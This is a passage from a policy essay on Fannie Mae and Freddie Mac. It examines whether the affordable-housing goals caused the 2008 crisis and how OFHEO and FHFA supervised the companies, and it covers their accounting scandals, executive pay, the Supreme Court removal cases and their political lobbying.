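| Private issuers and others | 7.8 million | $1.9 trillion |

By this count, government bodies and lenders under government programmes bore the risk on 71 per cent of the risky loans, or 59 per cent by value. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, criticises the count and points out that Wallison's conclusion depends on it. The total also depends heavily on how broadly its author defines a risky loan. Even an accurate count of who held the loans would not show why the holders bought them.

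The companies' own statements are better evidence of motive. Fannie Mae's annual report for 2006 described "significant adjustments" to how it found loans, and CEI's *Fannie and Freddie Helped Spawn the Mortgage Crisis* reads the passage as an admission that the goals led the company to buy mortgages it would once have refused. In 2008 Freddie Mac said its losses could have been lower if it had not had to balance its exposures against the goals. Both companies had reason to blame the government, but Fannie Mae made its disclosure before the worst losses, when it had less need of an excuse.

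The timing fits Wallison's theory less well. HUD did not raise the main targets between 2001 and 2004, and in 2005 it raised the two borrower-income targets by only two points. Private subprime lending grew rapidly over the same years, and HUD's goals did not apply to Wall Street. Wallison suggests that mortgage bankers outside HUD's jurisdiction went along with its policies out of fear. That might explain some extra lending to poorer families, but it seems unlikely to have caused a 750 per cent increase.

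### The case that managers chased profit and market share

The commission's majority mainly blamed risky practices on Wall Street and ineffective regulation, according to The American Spectator's *Peter Wallison vs. FCIC*. The majority attributed the failure of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to their managers' errors. In its view, the companies lowered their standards because they were losing business and the riskier loans were profitable. Wallison criticised this focus on managers' errors in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee.

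The best evidence for this explanation comes from the private securities. Ghent and colleagues examined 722,157 subprime and Alt-A loans made in California and Florida between 2004 and 2006 and sold into private securities. Only 27 per cent went to borrowers with incomes below the area median, while the target for the low- and moderate-income goal was between 50 and 53 per cent, so buying a typical slice of these loans would have lowered a company's score on that goal. At most 14 per cent met the special affordable definition, against targets of 20 to 23 per cent. The loans helped with the underserved areas goal, since more than half were in qualifying neighbourhoods, but that was the goal the companies were meeting most easily.

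Borrowers in the sample reported an average income of more than $100,000 but typically lived in neighbourhoods with below-average incomes. Fewer than half had fully documented their finances. Many borrowers or their lenders had probably exaggerated the borrowers' incomes to get the loans. A buyer desperate for goal credit would have preferred lower stated incomes, because a higher one could disqualify the loan. *Don't Blame the Affordable Housing Goals for the Financial Crisis* (2018), by NCRC, a group that campaigns for lending in poorer communities, makes a similar argument about the companies' Alt-A purchases.

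But the typical loan may not represent what the companies chose. A HUD study by Manchester found that the companies generally bought private securities with many qualifying loans, as Ghent and colleagues acknowledge. Issuers also tailored pools to them. Of 100 randomly chosen prospectuses, 47 described at least one pool made up entirely of loans small enough for the companies to buy, and one 2005 deal had a separate pool for each company. None of the 100 mentioned the housing goals, though they typically ran to 200 or 300 pages. A buyer could work out the goal credit for itself, however, which makes this omission weaker evidence.

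Ghent and colleagues also cite an internal document in which a senior executive at one of the companies called subprime investments highly profitable. Later research they cite found that the two companies earned more on private securities than other investors did. Profit is a sufficient reason to buy such securities, and many investors without housing goals bought them too.

### Housing policy within a wider boom

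Three other commissioners, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, thought both sides had oversimplified. They listed ten causes of the crisis, including global financial developments. They agreed that badly designed housing policy had distorted the market and contributed to unsound mortgages, but they also blamed poorly regulated lenders outside the banking system.

Under this account, the goals could still have mattered indirectly. Ghent and colleagues suggest that the goals gave the companies political cover to buy subprime securities, and that the companies may have used them to persuade regulators to accept loans with little documentation. Legislators may also have hesitated to restrain risky lending for fear of reducing the supply of affordable housing. Nobody has measured these effects, but they are plausible and could have been significant even if the goals never forced the companies to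 buy a bad loan.

### Tests at the income thresholds

Economists have tested the direct effect of the goals by using their sharp cut-offs. A loan to someone earning 99 per cent of the area median counts towards the low- and moderate-income goal, while a loan to someone earning 101 per cent does not. The two borrowers are otherwise much alike. If the companies needed more qualifying loans, they should have bought noticeably more just below the line, or lenders should have offered better terms there. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and in its simplest form it estimates:

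outcome = α + β × income ratio + τ × (1 if the loan counts, otherwise 0) + error

The outcome might be the interest rate or the chance of default. The β term accounts for how outcomes change gradually with income, and τ is the jump at the cut-off, which measures the effect of the goal.

Bhutta compared about 2,200 neighbourhoods with incomes between 88 and 92 per cent of the area median. From 1997 to 2002, the companies bought about 4 per cent more loans in neighbourhoods just below the 90 per cent line than in those just above it, and lenders made about 3 per cent more loans of the kind the companies could buy. This came to about 23 extra loans per neighbourhood over six years. Nationally, the goal would account for 25,000 extra loans if it affected only neighbourhoods close to the line, or 160,000 if the effect extended down to 70 per cent of median income. Bhutta also found smaller jumps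 at two income levels where no goal applied, so some of the measured effect may be due to chance.

For 2005 and 2006, when the targets were higher, Bhutta compared neighbourhoods that had newly qualified with others that had narrowly missed qualifying. The estimated effect on purchases was 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Bhutta also found no sign of a jump in subprime lending.

Moulton tested all three goals with data on individual loan applications from 1996–97 and 2006–07. The only clear increase in loan purchases was in 2006–07, when the companies were 1.1 percentage points (about 4 per cent) more likely to buy a loan if the borrower earned just under 60 per cent of the area median. Lenders did not make more loans to these borrowers, and Moulton found no increase in high-interest loans or foreclosures.

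To see how much damage this could have done, Moulton applied the top of the margin of error, 2.01 percentage points, to everyone earning between 40 and 60 per cent of the median. That gives about 21,600 extra purchases. If a quarter of those loans had become worthless, the loss would have been about $500 million, or 0.2 per cent of the $232 billion of capital the two companies lost.

Ghent and colleagues applied the same method to their subprime loans, comparing those within two percentage points of each cut-off. They found no jump in the number of loans, and none in interest rates after allowing for differences such as credit scores. Default was about two percentage points more likely for loans in neighbourhoods just below the 90 per cent line, but two points less likely for loans to borrowers just below the median income. With so many comparisons, one would expect a few stray results in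 both directions if the goals had no effect.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. In *The Subprime Crisis*, Avery and Brevoort (2015) also asked whether areas where lenders sold more loans to the companies had worse outcomes. An earlier version of their study found little evidence that the goals played a significant role. Bolotnyy (2012) studied the underserved areas goal in *The Government-Sponsored Enterprises and the Mortgage Crisis*, and Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fed Studies Blunt GSE Role in Meltdown* reports an estimated increase in credit of 2.5 to 5 per cent.

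These comparisons can seriously understate the effect of the goals, because they miss any increase that is the same on both sides of the income line. Suppose Fannie Mae is short of qualifying loans and responds by accepting smaller down payments from everyone. Its purchases rise from 100 to 130 both just below the line and just above it. The goal has caused 60 extra loans, but there is no jump at the line, so the estimate is zero. The method can also miss purchases far from the line, such as loans to much poorer families that count towards several goals at once.

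The data have gaps too. The records that Bhutta and Moulton used leave out the companies' purchases of loans made in an earlier year, which were 17 or 18 per cent of purchases in 2005. They also leave out purchases of private securities, although Ghent and colleagues largely fill that gap by studying the loans behind those securities. Tests on family homes do not cover apartment buildings, where a company could gain a lot of credit from one mortgage.

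Moulton's conclusion that the 1992 law could not have caused the crisis is therefore too strong. But a company that relaxed its standards for everyone would have taken on extra risk from loans that earned it no credit toward the housing goals. Relaxing them only for loans that counted would have been less risky, and would have produced a visible difference between loans on either side of the cutoff for goal credit. A general loosening makes more sense if managers wanted the additional business anyway. The companies would probably have bought most of their bad loans without the goals, though the goals made those purchases easier to defend.

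### Writing the duty into a charter

A charter could state the mission in general terms and let managers interpret it. This avoids the distortions that targets cause and lets the company adapt as the market changes. But outsiders cannot easily tell when the company has failed, and managers can describe almost anything as part of the mission. Bhutta cites an August 2008 Boston Globe article in which Freddie Mac's chief executive defended taking risks as part of the company's mission.

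A numeric target is easier to check, but the company will look for the cheapest way to meet it. Bhutta found that in 2005 and 2006 the only clear increase in purchases near the income line, about 6 per cent, was in neighbourhoods whose relative income had barely slipped below it. The effect faded in neighbourhoods that had declined further, where help was presumably more urgent. Bhutta also warns that an easy target can benefit the company more than the public, because meeting it makes the company look worthy of its privileges.

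Better design can limit this. Since 2010 the goals have set separate targets for different parts of the market, according to FHFA (2010), so a company can no longer make up for weak lending to home buyers by financing more flats. A charter could also deny credit towards the goals for securities issued by other firms, and withdraw it for any loan that defaults early. In Ghent and colleagues' sample, 15 per cent of loans were in serious default within two years. Withdrawing credit would make the company more careful, but might also lead it to avoid the families who most need help.

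Congress could instead pay for the public benefit openly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it wants a company to make 50,000 loans to poorer families, and each is likely to lose $3,000 more than the company can charge for the risk. If Congress sets a target without paying for it, the $150 million cost is hidden in the company's accounts and reduces the capital that protects taxpayers. If Congress pays the company $3,000 per loan, the cost appears in the budget, where legislators can compare it with other ways to help the same families, such as the cash transfers that Ghent and colleagues mention.

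The political drawback is that legislators have to vote for the money every year and can stop at any time, while a target requires no spending until the loans fail. A levy on the company is a compromise. The national Housing Trust Fund, for example, gets its money from a very small percentage of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's transactions, according to NLIHC's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and Housing Finance Reform*. A levy keeps the duty to poorer families separate from decisions about which loans are safe, but it raises less money when mortgage lending slows, which may be when those families need it most.

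A charter can combine a target with a payment if each has a separate purpose. The target should cover loans that meet the company's normal standards, so that the company cannot ignore poorer borrowers who are good risks. If legislators also want loans that a careful company would refuse, the government should pay the expected loss.

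## Supervising the enterprise, its accounts and its managers

Capital requirements and housing goals achieve little unless someone checks that the company meets them. The 1992 law left the housing goals with HUD and created OFHEO to keep Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac solvent. Creditors had less reason to monitor the companies because they expected a government rescue, so OFHEO had to do much of the monitoring alone.

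### OFHEO compared with a bank regulator

In 1991 Stanton set out the powers that federal bank regulators had and asked how they might apply to GSEs. Congress gave OFHEO only some of those powers.

| | Bank regulators | OFHEO, 1992 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Their own income, with no yearly vote | Fees from the two companies, but only as much as Congress approved each year |
| Capital | Could set requirements and raise them | Had to apply minimums fixed by law |
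| Misconduct | Could order a bank to stop, fine it, and remove its managers | Could order a company to stop and seek fines or repayment, but had no express power to remove managers |
| New activities | Could forbid those that looked too risky | HUD approved new programmes |
| Failure | Could appoint a conservator or a receiver | Could appoint only a conservator |

A receiver can wipe out a failed company's shareholders and close the company down, while a conservator runs the company and tries to preserve it. In *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, Stanton (2008) told Congress that the 1992 law had been the last clear chance to make the companies accountable, and he blamed their lobbying for the law's gaps.

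OFHEO's budget was probably its worst weakness. The companies funded it, so Congress's yearly vote on the budget saved taxpayers nothing, but the vote gave the companies' allies in Congress a regular chance to punish the regulator. OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) quotes a January 2000 memo to Franklin Raines, then Fannie Mae's chief executive, that lists "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process" among the company's political requests.

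OFHEO was legally independent, but its place inside HUD also left it open to investigation by HUD's inspector general. Members of Congress asked for four such investigations between 2002 and 2004. The head of Fannie Mae's lobbying department admitted under oath that the company had prompted the fourth, which concerned OFHEO's examination of Fannie Mae. In September 2004 the company's lobbyists also tried to get Congress to withhold $10 million from OFHEO until it had a new director, but Congress settled for a non-binding call to dismiss the current director.

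OFHEO did not have enough accountants to examine Fannie Mae on its own, so in 2003 it hired the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche. Fannie Mae had long objected to OFHEO's use of outside consultants, arguing that they would see confidential information. After the examination went badly for Fannie Mae, the company dismissed its auditor, KPMG, and hired Deloitte, which soon stopped working for OFHEO.

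This history comes largely from OFHEO, which had fought Fannie Mae for years, so the agency's judgements about motive may be biased. Its best evidence is harder to dismiss because it consists of the company's own memos and emails.

### Freddie Mac's hidden profits

In March 2002 Freddie Mac replaced its auditor, Arthur Andersen, with PricewaterhouseCoopers, which soon questioned accounting policies that Andersen had approved. In January 2003 Freddie Mac announced that it would have to correct its accounts for the previous three years. The law firm Baker Botts, which investigated for the board, found that the company had made several transactions solely to move unexpected profits into later years.

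*Problems at Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae* gives an early estimate that Freddie Mac had understated its earnings by about $4.5 billion. The final figure was about $5 billion, and OFHEO fined the company $125 million. The three most senior executives left in June 2003. Greg Parseghian, the new chief executive, lost the job in August because he had taken part in the same accounting strategy.

Hiding profits was a problem even though it meant Freddie Mac was richer than it had claimed. Investors valued steady growth, and managers who can secretly save up profits can use them to cover a later loss. Smoothed accounts also conceal swings in profit that a supervisor needs to see. If a company's profits swing whenever interest rates move, it may have hedged its mortgages badly.

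The episode reflects poorly on OFHEO. The agency had supervised Freddie Mac for a decade, but the errors emerged because the company changed its auditor.

### How Fannie Mae reached its 1998 target

OFHEO told the Senate in July 2003 that it would examine Fannie Mae's accounts too. The agency's main example of manipulation concerned the premiums the company paid for some mortgages.

Suppose Fannie Mae buys a $100,000 loan for $102,000 because the loan pays an unusually high interest rate. If it expects the borrower to keep the loan for ten years, it can deduct $200 of the $2,000 premium from its profit each year. Two years later interest rates fall, and the company now expects the borrower to refinance after five years in total. On the new estimate, it should have deducted $400 a year, or $800 so far. It has deducted only $400, so it must take the missing $400 from this year's profit.

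Interest rates fell in the second half of 1998, and the adjustment for all of Fannie Mae's loans came to about $440 million. According to OFHEO, recording the full amount would have pushed earnings per share below the level at which senior managers received any bonus. The company recorded $240 million and put off the rest. KPMG objected but still approved the accounts.

This was not enough for the maximum bonus, which required earnings of $3.23 a share. Managers brought forward a gain of nearly $109 million from housing tax credits, which they had planned to record in 1999. OFHEO's *Notice of Charges* (2006) alleges that they then took $3.9 million out of a $22.5 million holding account. The company reported earnings of exactly $3.23 a share.

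OFHEO published its first findings in September 2004. Fannie Mae disputed them and asked the SEC to decide. The company's lawyers had already argued that OFHEO had no authority to interpret accounting rules, and the talking points they drafted for Raines in April included "We're confident that we got this right". In December the SEC's chief accountant found that Fannie Mae had broken the rules on both premiums and derivatives, and Raines left within a week.

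OFHEO might not have won this argument without the SEC. The company could attack OFHEO's budget and question its expertise, but it had asked the SEC to judge the dispute and could hardly reject the decision.

In May 2006 OFHEO estimated that Fannie Mae had overstated its profits and capital by $10.6 billion. The correction the company announced in December was smaller, at $6.3 billion up to mid-2004. Fannie Mae also spent over $1 billion reconstructing its accounts and paid a $400 million penalty under settlements with OFHEO and the SEC. Shareholders, including people who had bought their shares after the misconduct, bore those costs.

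The accounting scandal differed from the 2008 collapse, in which bad mortgages caused most of the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Accounting Problems at Fannie Mae* reports no indication that either company had manipulated its accounts to hide fundamental financial problems, as Enron had. OFHEO was less reassuring about interest-rate risk, and thought that Fannie Mae's steady profits had obscured billions of dollars of economic losses when rates fell in 2002.

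The accounting scandal still made Fannie Mae harder to supervise in the years when it guaranteed many of the loans that later ruined it. The company did not publish corrected accounts for 2004 until December 2006, and until then its managers and OFHEO were busy with old accounts.

### Paying managers for a single number

Fannie Mae's annual bonuses for its top executives depended entirely on earnings per share. Each year the company set a minimum and a maximum earnings level. Until 2001 the bonus pool was half the target amount if earnings reached the minimum, and one and a half times the target if they reached the maximum. Earnings above the maximum did not increase the pool.

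If the target amount was, say, $20 million, managers shared nothing when earnings were just below the minimum, $10 million at the minimum, and $30 million at the maximum. A manager slightly short of the minimum had a strong reason to find another cent of earnings. Once earnings passed the maximum, managers gained by saving the surplus for the following year.

In 1999 Franklin Raines, Fannie Mae's chief executive, set a goal of doubling earnings per share to $6.46 by 2003. The board approved special stock options, worth about $103 million when granted, for all employees if the company met the goal. The head of internal audit told his staff, who were supposed to check the figures, that they should all have 6.46 "branded" in their brains. He had previously been the company's controller, so for a year he was auditing his own work.

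A company can raise its earnings per share without becoming more profitable. If it earns $4 billion and has one billion shares, it earns $4 a share. Buying back 5 per cent of the shares raises this to about $4.21, ignoring the cost of the purchase, and leaves less capital to absorb losses. Borrowing more to buy mortgages can also raise earnings per share, especially when the lenders expect the government to repay them. By tying bonuses to earnings per share, the plan therefore rewarded Fannie Mae's managers for using the guarantee more heavily.

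OFHEO gives the following figures for Raines's pay from 1998 to 2004, with options valued on the day the company granted them.

| Type of pay | $ million |
|---|---|
| Salary | 6.4 |
| Annual bonuses | 16.1 |
| Performance shares | 32.4 |
| Ordinary stock options | 31.9 |
| Special options for doubling earnings per share | 4.4 |
| Total (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding) | 91.1 |

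OFHEO says that earnings targets directly determined more than $52 million of this. That figure is too high by OFHEO's own description of the performance shares, because half of each award depended on strategic goals such as affordable housing. Counting only the half tied to earnings lowers the total to about $37 million. Fannie Mae always paid these awards at or near the maximum, though.

Layton, in the Furman Center account, considers $91.1 million over seven years far too much for the head of a heavily subsidised company with one competitor. Fannie Mae's pay consultants had compared the company with ordinary firms, whose managers compete without a federal subsidy. But the sum was tiny beside the billions of dollars that Layton thinks the companies diverted from borrowers each year, and the pay plan did more harm through the behaviour it encouraged in managers.

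OFHEO could legally forbid excessive pay. Fannie Mae argued in 1996 that OFHEO should review only the board's process for setting pay. When OFHEO later gave Congress pay figures for individual executives, the company's lobbyists warned that members who released them could face prosecution.

Other financial firms used several performance measures. American Express, for example, considered shareholder returns, revenue and return on equity as well as earnings growth. A charter could require a similar mix and delay part of each bonus until the loans behind that year's profit are several years old.

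### What the executives lost, and what the courts decided

In December 2006 OFHEO brought charges against Raines, finance chief Timothy Howard and controller Leanne Spencer, seeking more than $200 million in fines and repaid bonuses. They settled in April 2008 for about $31 million, including $24.7 million from Raines, according to American Banker's *Former Top Fannie Mae Executives Settle with OFHEO*.

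Even these figures overstate what the executives gave up. Raines's share included stock options worth $15.6 million when issued, the Los Angeles Times' *Raines pays in Fannie Mae scandal* reports, but Fannie Mae's share price had since fallen and the options might never be worth anything. The three executives gave about $2 million to charity, and the company's insurer paid another part of the settlement. Howard's lawyer called the settlement "a capitulation by Ofheo", according to CorpWatch's *US*. In a statement quoted by LawFuel, Raines said he accepted accountability as Fannie Mae's leader but strongly denied the allegations.

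Shareholders had sued the executives for fraud. In September 2012, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Raines without a trial in *In Re Fannie Mae Securities Litigation* (2012). He found no direct evidence that Raines had intended to deceive investors, as Warenik reports in *Former Fannie Mae chief cleared in federal court*. Leon also ruled for Howard and, that November, for Spencer. Fannie Mae and KPMG settled with the shareholders for $153 million in 2013.

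These rulings do not mean the accounts were right. Courthouse News explains that the shareholders had to prove either intent to deceive or an extreme departure from ordinary care. An executive can oversee bad accounts, and receive bonuses because of them, even if no one can prove either.

A charter could therefore require managers to return any bonus they would not have received under the corrected accounts, regardless of what they knew. If OFHEO is right, this rule would have recovered the 1998 bonuses. It would probably not have recovered the special options, because Fannie Mae earned more than $6.46 a share in 2003 even by the corrected accounts. But the company was below its minimum capital requirement that year, so a charter should also bar bonuses for any year in which the company misses that requirement.

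### Why public directors changed little

Fannie Mae's board failed to stop much of this, even though it included five presidential appointees. Congress had given those five no separate job, only the same duty to the company and its shareholders as the elected directors. They served one-year terms, and the other directors could always outvote them.

Fannie Mae's directors depended on its managers for information. In June 2003 Daniel Mudd, then chief operating officer, wrote to the head of human resources that the office of the chairman, Franklin Raines, had to review anything passing to or from the board. Mudd later said that the instruction applied only to the head of human resources, but the head of the board's audit committee told the regulator, OFHEO, that he found it shocking.

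Fannie Mae's directors did not push very hard for more information. The minutes record no discussion of Freddie Mac's accounting trouble until June 2003, more than four months after it was announced. The chairman of Fannie Mae's audit committee did not read the report Baker Botts published on Freddie Mac. The board eventually received a comparison of the two companies' accounting from Spencer, the controller responsible for Fannie Mae's own accounts. It listed 31 issues at Freddie Mac and discussed four in detail.

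Some supposedly independent directors also had ties to Fannie Mae through charities. In 2003 the board decided that a director was not independent if the company or its foundation gave $100,000 or more a year to a charity connected with that director. The board looked back five years for other financial ties but counted only future donations. At least three directors would have failed the test if it had looked back five years for donations too.

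President George W. Bush stopped filling the five public seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008. A public director could have been more useful with a small staff, a right to see any document, and a legal duty to report serious concerns to the regulator. Managers might still hide things from such a director, but hiding documents the director had a legal right to see would itself be evidence for the regulator.

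### Signs that an overseer could have read

In its 1996 annual report, Fannie Mae boasted that its earnings growth was steadier than that of ten other large companies. This was a warning sign. Fannie Mae held huge numbers of mortgages whose value moved with interest rates, so its profits should have been fairly uneven.

A supervisor who also knew the bonus targets could have tested whether such results were plausible. Suppose honest forecasts of earnings around $3.23 a share typically miss by about 5 per cent, or 16 cents, an error invented here for illustration. Actual earnings would then land within a cent of the forecast about one year in twenty, and would do so three years in a row in about one of every 8,000 three-year periods. From 1996 to 2003 Fannie Mae's earnings were at or near the maximum bonus target every year except 2001, when they were well above it. This pattern is less surprising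 given that managers helped to set the targets, but that does not make it reassuring.

Several other signs were visible to an examiner who asked for the right documents:

- KPMG had recorded its disagreement over the $200 million in 1998, almost five years before OFHEO began its special examination.
- In 2001 a new rule made reported profits less steady, and Fannie Mae began to calculate bonuses from its own measure of "core business earnings" instead.
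- The head of internal audit answered partly to the finance chief, and his pay depended on the profits he was auditing.
- In 2003 three employees raised concerns about the accounts. One of them, Roger Barnes, alleged deliberate manipulation, and the company quickly settled his claims without telling OFHEO about them when he first made them.

Freddie Mac's accounting correction in January 2003 should have been the clearest warning, since the two companies were in the same business and both liked to report smooth profits. OFHEO was slow to respond, announcing its examination of Fannie Mae six months later, but it still acted well before Fannie Mae's board did.

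None of these signs proves manipulation, since a well-hedged company can have steady profits and employees can be wrong about accounting. But a supervisor doesn't need proof to ask for the working papers, and Fannie Mae's habit of disputing OFHEO's authority on research, pay and consultants was a reason to ask for them sooner.

### What the 2008 law gave FHFA

In July 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO with FHFA and closed most of the gaps shown in the earlier table. FHFA could raise capital requirements, limit the companies' portfolios, review new products, remove managers, restrict their severance pay and put a company into receivership. It took over the housing goals from HUD and supervised the Federal Home Loan Banks. The companies' fees funded FHFA, so its budget did not need a yearly vote in Congress.

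Stanton still thought the new agency had less authority than a bank regulator. He estimated that it would have to write 25 to 30 sets of rules before it could use some of its main powers, including the power to raise capital requirements, and the companies had usually dominated such rulemaking. The law also required FHFA to consult the chairman of the Federal Reserve, but only until the end of 2009.

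Nobody knows how well these powers would have worked on healthy companies, because FHFA took control of both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac less than six weeks after the law passed. It has run the companies it regulates ever since. Bill Pulte, who became FHFA's director in March 2025, made himself chairman of both boards.

### The President's power to remove the regulator

Congress gave FHFA's director a five-year term and allowed the President to dismiss the director only "for cause". It wanted the director to be able to make unpopular decisions about capital or lending without fear of losing the job.

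In Collins v. Yellen (2021), shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac argued that the FHFA director's protection from dismissal without cause was unconstitutional, and seven of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed. A year earlier, the Court had ruled that the President must be able to dismiss the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Defenders of the FHFA director's protection argued that FHFA was smaller than the Bureau and that, as conservator, it often acted on behalf of a private company, but the Court thought neither difference mattered. President Joe Biden dismissed FHFA's director, Mark Calabria, on the day of the ruling.

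The shareholders gained much less than the President did. They had wanted the Court to undo the 2012 agreement that sent nearly all the companies' profits to the Treasury. The Court refused to treat the agreement as void because the directors who carried it out had held office lawfully. It left lower courts to decide whether the limit on dismissing them had harmed the shareholders.

After Collins, legislators could still hope to protect a regulator from dismissal without cause by replacing the single director with a commission. The Court had allowed such protection for the Federal Trade Commission since 1935, but it overruled that precedent by six votes to three in Trump v. Slaughter on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect the members of any commission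 that wields executive power. In the Court's view, this power includes writing binding rules for private parties, judging cases within the agency and suing in the government's name, all of which a regulator of government-sponsored enterprises would do.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors from removal because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". Congress could therefore consider making the Federal Reserve the supervisor of a chartered company. But as the dissenters in Slaughter pointed out, the Court did not explain how much the Federal Reserve could change before it lost the exception. Each new duty might weaken its claim to the exception, a considerable risk for the central bank.

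### A regulator the company can capture or one the President can command

OFHEO shows how a company can wear down its regulator through Congress. Such pressure is persistent and nearly always pushes towards lower capital requirements and less scrutiny. It attracts little attention because few voters follow the budget of a small office inside the housing department.

A President's influence is easier to see, and it can make supervision looser or stricter. Before an election, a President might want the director to allow cheaper and riskier mortgages. But a President can also support a regulator against the companies' friends in Congress, and the Bush administration did favour stricter supervision. Since 2008 there has been a further conflict of interest, because the President commands both the director, who regulates the companies, and the Treasury, which holds a large financial stake in them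 and would gain if their value rose.

Between these two, the regulator that answers to the President seems less dangerous, because voters at least know whom to blame. Congress can also limit what the regulator may do on the President's orders, for example through the capital minimum described earlier, which the regulator may raise but not lower. If Congress chose a commission, it could require votes from members of both parties to relax a safety rule. The Congressional Research Service lists such requirements among the options that remain after Slaughter, but warns that they can make an agency slow or unable to act. A charter should therefore apply them only to decisions that weaken protection, and let a simple majority tighten the rules.

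Dividing supervision between agencies helps less than it used to. The SEC's 2004 verdict carried weight partly because the SEC was independent of both OFHEO and Fannie Mae, but after Slaughter the President can probably dismiss SEC commissioners too. Fixed rules also need someone who can enforce them in court. In Collins, the Court rejected the shareholders' claim that the profit agreement exceeded FHFA's legal powers, because the 2008 law bars judges from interfering with FHFA's work as conservator. A regulator needs this freedom in an emergency, when a lawsuit could block a rescue, but in normal times a charter should let an outsider, such as Congress's auditor, ask a court to enforce the capital minimum.

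## Limiting the enterprise's political influence

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had an unusually strong reason to spend money on politics because Congress wrote their rules on capital, housing goals and supervision, and could rewrite them at any time. New laws rarely single out an ordinary bank, which shares a general charter with thousands of rivals, but each of these two companies had its own law. Jim Leach, an Iowa Republican who criticised them for years in the House of Representatives, points out in The Christian Science Monitor's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac wielded big clout in Washington* that a change to their charters could mean billions of dollars more or less in profit.

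Layton, in the Furman Center account, describes a "subsidy lobbying cycle" in which the law grants a privilege, the privilege raises profits, and the company spends part of those profits defending the privilege. Stanton adds that as Fannie Mae grew, more builders, estate agents and bankers depended on it, and they defended it in Washington partly because they were afraid to offend it. Their support helped bring favourable laws, which let the company grow further.

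Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent far less on defending their privilege than they gained from it. They spent $22.6 million on lobbying in 2005, according to Inside Mortgage Finance, while Layton puts their gain from cheap debt that year at $5.4 billion. Lobbying would have paid for itself if it raised their chance of keeping that gain by just half a percentage point. The same $5.4 billion comes to about $50 for each of roughly 110 million American households, which is too little to make most people follow a bill on capital requirements. Taxpayers also had no losses to complain about yet, although they were carrying the risk.

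Some of the losers were well organised, though. Reiss argues that the companies used their hybrid structure to protect excess profits at the expense of competitors as well as taxpayers. FM Policy Focus, a lobbying group funded partly by General Electric's mortgage insurance business, campaigned to contain them. National Mortgage News reports that General Electric spent $9.66 million on lobbying in the first half of 2003, about as much as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together. But a competitor mainly wants to keep a subsidised company out of its own market, and has much less reason to care whether that company could survive a housing crash.

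### Where the money went

From 1998 until the takeover in 2008, Freddie Mac spent $94.8 million on lobbyists and Fannie Mae spent $79.5 million, as Chernoff (2008) reports in *Fannie & Freddie*. This made them the country's 12th and 20th largest lobbying clients. According to ProPublica, only the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Medical Association spent more than the two combined. Layton also combines their spending when ranking them among the five largest spenders in 2005. Using early figures for that year, Inman (2006) ranked Freddie Mac 11th and Fannie Mae 15th among corporations.

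The official lobbying totals omit a lot of spending because the law does not require every consultant to register. Freddie Mac's internal documents show that it paid $11.7 million to 52 outside lobbyists and consultants in 2006. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, received $300,000 for promoting the company's business model. Reformers were then trying to shrink the company's portfolio, and Viet Dinh, a former Justice Department official, also received $300,000 for a legal analysis suggesting that it might be unconstitutional for the government to force Freddie Mac to sell assets.

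Like other corporations, Freddie Mac could not legally give its own money to candidates for federal office. Instead, it used company resources to put on 85 fundraising events between 2000 and 2003, which raised about $1.7 million, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Federal Home Loan Mortgage Corporation (Freddie Mac) Pays Largest Fine* (2006). The events were called "Political Risk Management" in papers for its board. Public Citizen, the advocacy group whose complaint led to the commission's case, counted at least 19 events for lawmakers who oversaw the company.

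In April 2006, Freddie Mac paid a $3.8 million penalty, then the largest in the Federal Election Commission's history. It neither contested nor conceded that the fundraisers were illegal, but it admitted making an illegal $150,000 contribution to the Republican Governors Association. The penalty was more than twice what the events had raised, but by Layton's estimate the two companies gained that much from cheap debt in about six hours.

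Fannie Mae relied on contributions from individual executives and on "soft money", large donations to political parties. National Mortgage News reports that after Congress banned soft money in 2002, the company set up a political action committee, a fund that can legally give to candidates.

Both companies also hired people with political connections. James Johnson, Fannie Mae's chief executive from 1991 to 1998, had chaired Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, and his successor, Franklin Raines, had been President Clinton's budget director. Stanton thinks such appointments are a weakness of the GSE form, because a company whose survival depends on its charter chooses leaders partly for their skill in handling politicians. When Leach proposed tighter rules in 1992, the companies needed to hire more Republicans, and a former colleague who had just become one of their lobbyists called to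 thank him.

The Fannie Mae Foundation, the company's charitable arm, spent $81 million in 2002, including $49 million on advertising. Roll Call's *Foundation Gives Fannie Shelter From the Storm* (2003) found that the foundation had given $28 million over a decade to about a dozen groups that had supported the companies in letters or testimony to Congress. The foundation replied that it gave money to nearly 700 organisations a year and ignored their views on legislation. It also said it was completely independent of the company, but Raines chaired it, and he and other Fannie Mae executives held 11 of its 19 board seats.

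It is unclear how much loyalty the grants bought. Bruce Marks, who ran a housing group that refused the money, called it "hush money". The chairman of the Enterprise Foundation, which received $11.1 million over the decade, said the grants were about 2 per cent of his budget, too little to sway him. The National Urban League, which had received $1 million, joined other housing groups in praising the companies to Congress. But it then disappointed the companies by testifying that HUD should keep supervising them, because it feared the Treasury would be too lax in enforcing their duty to poorer families.

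Fannie Mae's local "partnership offices", which Johnson began opening in 1991, were the clearest mixture of charity and lobbying. Officially, they supported affordable housing. A company executive quoted by Philanthropy Roundtable said that when Congress debated new regulations, Fannie Mae could ask its partners in cities with these offices to write in. HUD concluded after a year-long investigation that the company had used the offices primarily to lobby Congress, according to insideARM's *HUD Review*. In 2005, when it was deep in its accounting scandal, Fannie Mae closed a grass-roots lobbying operation, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Scales Back Lobbying; Freddie Forges Ahead*.

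### Writing the 1992 law

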